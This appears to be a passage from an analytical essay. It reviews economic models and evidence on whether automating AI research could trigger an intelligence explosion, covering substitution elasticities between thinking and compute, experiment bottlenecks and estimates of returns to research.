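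Most of the variation in his data came from the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce moved online. Those jobs were the easiest to do from home, so we can learn little from them about the others. Government stimulus also supported output at the time.

Even perfect data on a shift of that size could mislead. Suppose two kinds of firm make interchangeable goods. The first needs three hours of remote work and one hour of on-site work to make a unit, and the second needs one hour of remote work and three of on-site work. With 100 hours of each type of work available, each kind of firm makes 25 units, for a total of 50.

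As remote hours increase, the first kind of firm expands, the second shrinks, and each extra remote hour adds a quarter of a unit of output. Output stops growing at 100 units once remote hours have tripled, because by then the second kind of firm has closed and all on-site work goes to the first kind. An economist who had only seen remote hours double would conclude that the two types of work are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity, and would predict that a thousandfold increase in remote hours raises output 500-fold.

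No firm in this example can replace an on-site hour with a remote one. All of the apparent substitution comes from customers switching between firms. It ends once they have all switched, whereas in a CES function substitution can continue indefinitely.

Fitting a CES function to small or short-lived changes can also make bottlenecks look stronger than they are. A firm that can't replace a scarce input this year may redesign its product or its factory over twenty years. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is higher when machines have time to take over new tasks. The estimate can therefore be wrong in either direction, and how well the function fits past data doesn't show which.

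### Sectors that grow on their own

A single production function for the whole economy also assumes that everything feeds into one final product. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this and argues that Amdahl's ceiling of $1/(1-s)$ applies to the economy only if all sectors have to grow together. In the Industrial Revolution, making ten times as much cloth did not require ten times as much corn. Farm machinery released workers, who went to the factories.

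The author, who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, imagines automated mines and factories that produce most of their own machines. They would need electricity, raw materials and a few outside goods, such as computer chips. They would not need more doctors or more houses in San Francisco, so shortages of those would not slow them down.

How far such a complex could grow depends on how much it has to buy from outside. Suppose it needs outside goods worth 1% of its output, and the rest of the world can sell it at most $1 trillion worth a year. Its output could then reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of today's world economy, before the weak link, its supply of outside goods, stopped its growth.

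A commenter on the post replied that almost everything in a modern economy is within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire. A self-sufficient complex would therefore have to make nearly all of these staples at competitive prices, so it would be as large and varied as a big country's economy, and Amdahl's law would apply fairly well inside it. The author accepted that the $1/(1-s)$ limit holds at first, but argued that it stops holding once the complex makes enough of its own inputs. A stripped-down core could also be much smaller than today's industry, which mostly makes consumer goods.

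They agreed that the answer depends on how small a self-sufficient set of industries can be. Nobody has measured this, and it can't be worked out from the task elasticity. Prices also matter, because GDP values goods at what buyers will pay. If these industries produced far more motors and steel than anyone wanted, the prices of those goods would collapse, and measured GDP would grow much less than tonnage.

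Economists can model such a sector. Trammell and Korinek rely on a similar mechanism when they find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, and Davidson and colleagues' network of sectors allows for it. The objection applies mainly to formulas that use one elasticity and one automated share for the whole economy.

### Picking the low apples

Models of AI research make a similar simplification when they describe the state of knowledge with a single number, such as algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, use two numbers instead. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents work faster but reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach a share $h$ of the apples, the fraction left on the tree is

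$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H},$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose agents can reach half of the apples and find them four times as fast for the same money. With $r_H = 1$ and $r_A = 4$, the tree looks like this:

| Spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only |
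|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 68% |
| 1 | 37% | 51% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |

The agents start faster than people and then stall. Doubling their budget from 1 to 2 adds almost nothing, so an agent that matches a person's week of work can't match two weeks by running twice. The cheapest plan is to spend about 0.27 on agents to clear a third of the tree, which would cost 0.41 with people alone, and then switch to people. After the switch, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before agents were available.

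Each new generation of AI models is more capable and brings another one-time jump. Most other economic models of automated research assume that AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them with copies, and in both cases a more capable AI speeds up progress permanently.

The two kinds of economic model can fit the same data and still give different forecasts. Suppose each new AI model brings a jump worth three months of ordinary progress, and companies release one every six months. Research then goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI multiplies people's productivity, the speed-up stays at 1.5 even if AI stops improving. If each new AI model instead quickly uses up the easy gains within its reach, the speed-up falls back to 1 soon after the last release. Frequent releases would smooth out the jumps, so a chart of past progress might look the same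 in both cases.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mainly from attempts to train small language models faster. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together made training 11% faster, mostly by adjusting settings. In a public competition, contributors have cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions cut it by about 1% each.

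Cunningham and colleagues add a single-run test from July in which an agent's gains on a similar task levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The results in both papers also come from particular models at particular times. The theory predicts that newer models will reach higher levels, so those measured in early 2026 are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Checking whether gains still level off with each new generation is more useful.

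The apple-picking model also allows for an explosion. Agents that improve AI make the next generation taller, and the process sustains itself if each gain in height brings enough new apples within reach to produce a larger gain in the next generation. If each gain is half as large as the one before, all the later gains together only equal the first. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which forecasters can only learn one generation at a time.

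Cunningham and Shetty call the version with feedback a proof of concept. It leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, the scarcity of computing power for experiments, and the possibility that a deep human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents. Each could change the results substantially. The model is more useful as evidence that the usual equations leave something out than as a replacement for them.

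### What the modellers themselves conclude

Cunningham and eight co-authors give the most detailed explanation of what such equations can and can't show. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow has a strength, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the strengths around a loop gives the strength of that loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the loops leading from algorithms back to new algorithmic improvements add up to more than 1.

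For example, suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.5% faster. That loop has a strength of 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect research directly, with a strength of $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so the acceleration fades. If 1% more capable AI instead found improvements 0.7% faster, the total would be 1.06, and the acceleration would not fade.

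This condition describes only the present, because the strengths can change. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half the compute at the start, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient raises it by a factor of 2. The loop might be strong enough to cause a burst of acceleration and then weaken as the other process comes to use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts growth spurts and think they are likely.

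They also try to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If returns to research are 1, acceleration sustains itself when each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was roughly zero, so productivity rose about 9% per point. They think the engineers exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower.

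This looks like evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today. But the 15% depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that. Putting each one into their condition, with research input still tripling every year, gives very different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
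| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (all parts of AI development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, the 9% would be enough. One could reasonably reject that combination, because the 9% is probably too high and research input has probably been growing faster than threefold since companies began running large numbers of coding agents. Still, the conclusion depends on which published numbers one chooses, as it does for Jones and Tonetti.

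Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and say they may have the wrong model. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his coauthor Parker Whitfill call the paper a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They put more weight on figures that AI companies could publish, such as how much of their research budget goes to running AI agents.

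The equations also leave out politics. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A society that refuses to build data centres could stop an acceleration that, according to the condition, is already under way.

Watching the speed of progress may not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep spending more. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. A forecaster who waits for a visible jump could therefore conclude that the number is above 1 when it isn't, or fail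 to notice that it already is.

### Judgement without equations

A forecaster who puts the equations aside and uses judgement still relies on the same quantities, without stating them. Someone who expects AI to affect the economy as electricity did has assumed that it will take over tasks at about the same pace and that the remaining tasks will hold back output about as much. Good's 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion also relied on an unstated assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

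Forecasts without a model also vary widely. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8% chance. These numbers don't show whether the two groups disagreed about bottlenecks, returns to research or how soon AI could do the work.

People can use a model to find out why their forecasts differ. The Bayesian Investor blog traces nearly all of the gap between its growth forecast and Jones and Tonetti's to one question, whether robots will match typical workers by about 2030 or only in the 2040s or later. Both sides can watch for evidence on that question while still disagreeing about growth.

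This is a good defence of using models to organise an argument, but it doesn't make their forecasts accurate. A precise figure such as 2.5% growth in 2075 can inspire more confidence than a vague hunch, even if it rests on equally weak evidence. Reporting how the answer changes across the plausible range of each input would reduce that danger, although it can't correct an equation that has the wrong form.

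Extending the trend in AI capabilities avoids choosing elasticities, and for short periods it may work better than any of these models. But it implicitly assumes that the computing power used to train leading AI models will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, or that algorithms, which have improved over the same period, can improve enough to make up for a slowdown.

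## How easily can thinking replace compute and other scarce inputs?

Forecasters on both sides expect AI to supply a great deal of cheap thinking. They disagree about how much that thinking can achieve while something else, such as computer chips, stays scarce. The equations express the answer as an elasticity of substitution, and papers use the same letter, σ, for three different ones:

| Elasticity | What it measures | Values in use |
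|---|---|---|
| Capital-labour | How much more machinery firms use per worker when machines get relatively cheaper | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Task | How far more of one task makes up for less of another | 0 to 1 |
| Compute-labour | In AI research, how far more thinking makes up for fewer experiments | about 0 to 2.6 |

Economists have many estimates of the capital-labour elasticity and little direct evidence on the other two, so forecasters often borrow from it.

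### From machines and workers to tasks

Almost all estimates of the capital-labour elasticity are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that argues for a mean of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021) and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025).

These estimates are upper limits on the task elasticity because they include firms' decisions to give machines new tasks. In the earlier example, machines can do 90% of tasks and the task elasticity is 0.5. Suppose firms go from one machine per worker to ten. If they use the new machines only on tasks they have already automated, output per worker rises from 2 to 3.6. If they also automate more tasks, up to the 90% limit, it rises to 11. An economist who watched the whole adjustment would conclude that machines replace workers very easily, although the task elasticity stayed at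 0.5.

The 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti choose for the task elasticity is therefore the highest value that fits the meta-analysis. If Oberfield and Raval are right, the task elasticity could be as high as 0.7. Other modellers use capital-labour estimates as if they were estimates of the task elasticity itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists models of AI-driven growth that set the task elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67 based on such estimates, and itself uses 0.61. If capital-labour estimates are upper limits on the task elasticity, these models probably understate bottlenecks.

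It's also unclear how well evidence about older machines applies to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, points out that Oberfield and Raval studied traditional capital. The model's own results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers.

The exact task elasticity may matter less to whether an intelligence explosion happens than the debate about it suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models an explosion as requiring the share of research tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The paper's measure of that speed must exceed 1. It is 3.45 at the paper's central values, and would still be 1.35 if the task elasticity were zero. Learning the true elasticity would remove only 2% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion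 happens. But the model includes compute only for running AI workers and leaves out experiments, the input sceptics worry about most.

### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also use evidence from computers. The share of income in US private business that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. This suggests that computing complements the rest of the economy.

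But the decline is too small to support an elasticity as low as 0.3 by itself. Suppose computing has become only ten times cheaper relative to other inputs since 2000, a cautious figure. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses, computers' share of income would have dropped from 4.3% to 0.9%. The actual drop to 3.0% implies an elasticity of 0.84, and a larger fall in price would imply one even closer to 1. The likely explanation is that computers kept taking over new tasks, which held up their share. In that case, 0.84 is another upper limit, and the true elasticity could be well below it.

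### Experiments as the weak link

An AI company that automated its researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this need for compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both at three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show how much a lab's progress would slow without them.

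For that they borrow an elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated for US manufacturing in 2014. If thinking and experiments contribute equally at the start and compute is fixed, the two-input CES function multiplies research input by these factors as thinking grows:

| Compute-labour elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
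| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | unlimited |

The table uses a starting weight of one half for thinking in research input. Under the cost-share rule, that weight should equal thinking's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. A weight of one third lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 32 to 7.6 at an elasticity of 0.83.

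Progress at five times the old speed would still be remarkable, but it might not keep accelerating. Epoch AI's researchers say that at an elasticity of 0.7 an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They don't show the calculation, but Davidson and Houlden's median exponents give a similar answer. With those exponents, progress accelerates only while 1% more thinking adds at least 0.42% to research input. It adds 0.5% at the start, but at an elasticity of 0.7 this falls below 0.42% once thinking has grown 2.2-fold.

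The researchers at Epoch AI also argue from history that programming libraries and laboratory machines automated much of research without dramatically accelerating it. But they wrote before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably, and this evidence is about complementary tasks, not experiments. They knew of no good estimate of the compute-labour elasticity, and they didn't rule out a value of 1 or more.

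### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this elasticity at leading AI companies. They begin by working out why it matters. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as before (the return to extra research effort, and how quickly ideas get harder to find), the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity:

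| Compute-labour elasticity | Progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the weight of thinking in research is above β |
| Above 1 | λ is above β, so returns to research are above 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps research input, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

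To estimate the elasticity, they look at how companies responded to prices. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible chooses its inputs so that

$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma$ is the compute-labour elasticity, $C$ is experiment compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ percent more compute per employee. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives the elasticity as its slope.

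The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The regressions have 27 firm-years, but the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where those exist, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental costs of the chips each company was probably using.

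The slope is 2.58, which would make compute and thinking strong substitutes. But as AI models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This adds a term for training compute, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}.$$

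The estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became much more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is how they would behave if compute and researchers were substitutes. They also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments, even though the rapid growth of the largest training runs was raising the price of each one, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements.

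### One number on both sides

Neither estimate can carry much weight, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. So $C$ is $T/3$, and the left side of the second equation becomes

$$\ln T - \ln H - \ln 3.$$

Training compute now appears on both sides of the regression, which is partly why it explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee. The regression also assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changed, so the −0.10 comes from how headcounts moved with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

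The shared term also undermines their test for choosing between the two versions. They argue that if the first were right, adding training compute to it should not change the slope. But training compute is already part of the outcome, so adding it would probably change the slope whichever version was right.

The assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, one to three, may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. A wrong assumption would not harm the regressions if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

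The estimate for raw compute also has problems. Compute per employee rose for a decade while compute got cheaper, and the regression attributes the whole rise to prices. If companies bought more compute because they discovered that larger models worked better, the true elasticity is lower. Whitfill and Wu try to correct for such problems by isolating changes in relative prices, using local wages for skilled workers, which a single AI company hardly affects. They get 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate for raw compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop takes the elasticity from above 1 to below 1, which changes the condition for an explosion.

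A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. They added that nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

### Why the bottleneck might be weaker in AI research

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that estimates from factories exaggerate them. Those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more.

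Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems that do research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. This is a small sample of guesses, but a factory would be unlikely to gain as much by replacing average workers with excellent ones.

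Davidson also points out that the low estimates imply a low limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. At an elasticity of 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed it up only about fivefold. He finds a limit below tenfold implausible, and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, because abundant researchers could do so much to save compute. They could stop failing experiments early, optimise every part of the software and run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He bases his view of the limit on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through such examples, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low limit.

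Finally, in the CES function, every path to better AI needs experiments. Davidson thinks there may be several paths, such as better software around existing models or data that AI systems generate for themselves, and that a company needs only one that uses little compute. A sceptic therefore has to show that limited compute would block all of them.

He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives about a 10% chance to a different event, in which algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Erdil puts more weight on bottlenecks from experiments and real-world data, but describes his own arguments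 as not very strong. He thinks that if they fail, an explosion is about as likely as not.

Davidson expects that an elasticity of 0.83 would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. That is roughly right for the speed of progress after a tenfold increase in thinking, where the table gives 2.8 instead of 3.2. It is less clearly right for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a 900-fold increase in thinking. If thinking and experiments had equal weight before that increase, an elasticity of 0.83 would cut the returns to research in their median case from 1.2 to about 0.5. Progress would jump to a much higher speed and then slow down. Keeping the returns above 1 would require an elasticity above about 0.95. Because the median returns start so close to the threshold of 1, even a mild bottleneck can prevent an explosion.

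### Applying the formula to the past

Readers of Davidson's note proposed another test, which is to apply the same formula to a time when researchers had far less compute. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since 2012, when AlexNet's win in an image-recognition contest made neural networks popular. The research workforce has grown by a factor of a few thousand. If the two inputs have equal weight today and the elasticity is 0.7, the formula implies that research input in 2012 was at least 20 million times smaller than it is now, even with today's workforce. Ideas were easier to find then, but hardly by enough to make up for that.

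The formula is also symmetrical, so it limits what compute can do as well as what thinking can do. If AI companies had today's staff but only an abacus for their calculations, someone who assumed equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7 would conclude that no number of modern chips could speed up progress more than fivefold. The mistake is to assume equal weights when one input is obviously the bottleneck. Equal weights may be reasonable today, since AI companies compete hard for both researchers and chips. But if the elasticity is well below 1, this balance would be a remarkable coincidence, because compute has grown much faster than the workforce.

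A low elasticity also implies that companies should spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year. Some of that spending pays for serving customers, so it is imperfect evidence about research, but compute's share doesn't appear to be shrinking.

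Davidson accepted the argument as strong evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between thinking and raw compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown enormously. In that case, a sceptic would expect spending on compute to rise, because companies have to buy more and more of it just to run the same number of experiments.

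That version also fits the past poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the total stock of chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run falls by roughly a quarter each year. Davidson argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it hasn't.

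### Better algorithms and cheaper experiments

The supply of experiments depends on algorithms as well as chips, because an algorithm that halves the cost of training a model to a given level also halves the cost of many experiments. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers that a company can run and the number of experiments. Doubling both inputs to a CES function doubles research input whatever the elasticity between compute and labour, so an explosion then requires only that λ exceed β.

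Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that better algorithms don't let companies run more near-frontier experiments, because companies use those algorithms to train more capable models and the experiments have to keep up. The disagreement about elasticity is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that take less compute as algorithms improve.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives evidence that thinking often can't replace compute. Josephson and colleagues reviewed the history of language models and separated improvements that work at any model size from those that help only large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is one that helps only large models. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, and its value became clear only as models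 grew. They estimate that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, mostly through the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and its variants.

They also trained a small version of GPT-2. Together, three improvements that work at any size cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.5, while the largest scale-dependent improvements can cut it by factors of 10 to 50. But they tested only one model size, so the split between the two groups relies heavily on their reading of the literature. They also left out improvements made after a model's main training, which often need smaller models but many experiments.

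Josephson replies to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than a whole research group had a few years ago. Progress may have continued because these mid-sized experiments kept growing, even as frontier-sized ones became rarer. If so, an explosion with fixed chips would lack this growth, which continued throughout the past decade.

Another way to model AI research with constant compute replaces the CES function with separate exponents for each effect:

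$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}\,(A^{a}C)^{p}\,(A^{b}N)^{q}.$$

Here $C$ is the fixed experiment compute and $N$ is the number of AI researchers before any gain from better algorithms. The exponent $a$ measures how much better algorithms stretch the compute, and $b$ measures how much they improve the researchers. The exponents $p$ and $q$ are the returns to each input. With $C$ and $N$ fixed, progress accelerates if

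$$ap + bq > \beta.$$

Suppose $p$ and $q$ are 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.25, which matches Davidson and Houlden's median case. If better algorithms stretch experiments and researchers equally, with $a$ and $b$ both 1, the left side is 0.6 and progress accelerates strongly. If they do nothing for experiments, so that $a$ is 0, the left side is 0.3 and progress barely accelerates. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.8, it is 0.24 and progress slows.

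The argument for this model is that a CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how accumulated knowledge makes the same inputs more productive later. That is a good reason to estimate $a$ and $b$, and nobody has yet measured $b$ for AI researchers. But the model multiplies the two inputs together, which sets the disputed compute-labour elasticity at exactly 1, so a shortage of experiments can never become a hard limit. If the same equation used a CES function with a lower elasticity, the research input would eventually grow only as fast as the slower-growing input, and $a$ would matter even more.

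### The short run and the long run

Elasticities usually rise with time, because firms can redesign their products and factories. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms are limited to existing production methods in the short run, but over longer periods invent methods that suit the inputs they have in abundance. This would explain why estimates based on short periods are well below 1, while the Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of 1, fits long-run growth well.

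Davidson applies this to AI companies. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, most of them might have little to do at first, because the company would have organised its research around scarce thinking and plentiful experiments. It would then find methods that use more thinking per experiment. People take years to reorganise research this way, but he suggests that fast AI systems could do it in days or weeks, in which case the long-run elasticity would apply almost immediately.

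The weak point is that finding new research methods is itself research. If the AI systems have to test each new method on the same scarce chips, thinking faster will not shorten the tests. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't consider it practical, and on a fixed stock of chips it would be self-defeating, because the AI researchers run on those chips too, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more compute than running the experiment.

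Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that a company has to develop better ways to divide research among many workers and combine their results, which can take time. If these methods improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion could be slower or fail to happen, even if the compute-labour elasticity is high.

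The supply of chips can also grow, given more time. Erdil doubts that a software explosion will happen with fixed compute, but thinks a broader acceleration is quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy and can help expand compute and data. A low compute-labour elasticity is therefore a much stronger argument against a tenfold acceleration within a few months than against one over a decade or two.

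## Do returns to research exceed one?

If scarce chips don't stop AI researchers from making progress, that progress speeds up when the returns to research, $r$, are above 1 and fades when they are below 1. Most published estimates of $r$ for software lie between 0.8 and 4, so they fall on both sides of this threshold.

### Why the threshold is one

In a simple example, a company has a fixed stock of chips, and AI has just taken over all its research. People have put 1,000 researcher-years into its software so far, and the AI workforce can do another 1,000 in a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work ($\lambda = 1$) and that the company upgrades its AI workers only when cumulative research has doubled, which first happens after a year.

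If $r$ is 1, that doubling of research makes the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The next doubling of research takes 2,000 researcher-years, which the larger workforce also completes in a year, so progress stays steady. If $r$ is 2, software efficiency and the workforce both quadruple, and the next doubling takes six months. If $r$ is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years.

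The idea production function gives the same threshold when upgrades are continuous. Doubling the software doubles research effort, which raises the pace of progress by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. After $n$ doublings, the pace has changed by a factor of

$$2^{n(\lambda-\beta)} = 2^{n\lambda(1-1/r)}.$$

The table applies this to ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, again with no duplication. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives as the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

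| Returns to research (r) | Pace after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 times slower | 9.2 years |
| 0.9 | 2.2 times slower | 5.4 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 3.8 years |
| 1.1 | 1.9 times faster | 2.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 times faster | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 27 times faster | 1.3 years |

If $r$ is 0.8, the twenty-first doubling would take 12 years. If $r$ is 1.2, the equation predicts infinitely good software after 3.4 years, although physical limits would push $r$ below 1 before then. An error of 0.2 in either direction in measuring $r$ can therefore change whether a model predicts that progress slows down or speeds up, as well as the dates it predicts.

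Crossing the threshold does not by itself change the pace much, though. After ten doublings, the pace is 13% slower than at the start if $r$ is 0.98, and 15% faster if $r$ is 1.02. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for several years.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, a shortcut that assumes both have grown steadily. In computer vision, for example, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a continuous growth rate in efficiency of 0.92 a year (doubling every year would be 0.69). The number of authors publishing on the subject grew at about 0.64 a year, so $r$ is about 1.45.

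The shortcut can fail badly when growth has been uneven. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the shortcut gives an estimate of 2.4 for $r$. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to 255 measurements of the program's efficiency, allowing for random jumps, their estimate was 0.83. One such jump came in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

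The lower figure is more reliable, but it may have little bearing on an AI workforce because the chess study's input is the number of tests, which resembles experiment compute more than thinking work.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate each. They started from a very wide guess, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 38, and updated it on that rate. The highest estimate, 3.5, is for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their efficiency doubled about every two years, much more slowly than in computer vision, but the number of authors publishing on them grew by only about 9% a year, against about 90% in computer vision. The two-year figure is inferred from a remark in another paper, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

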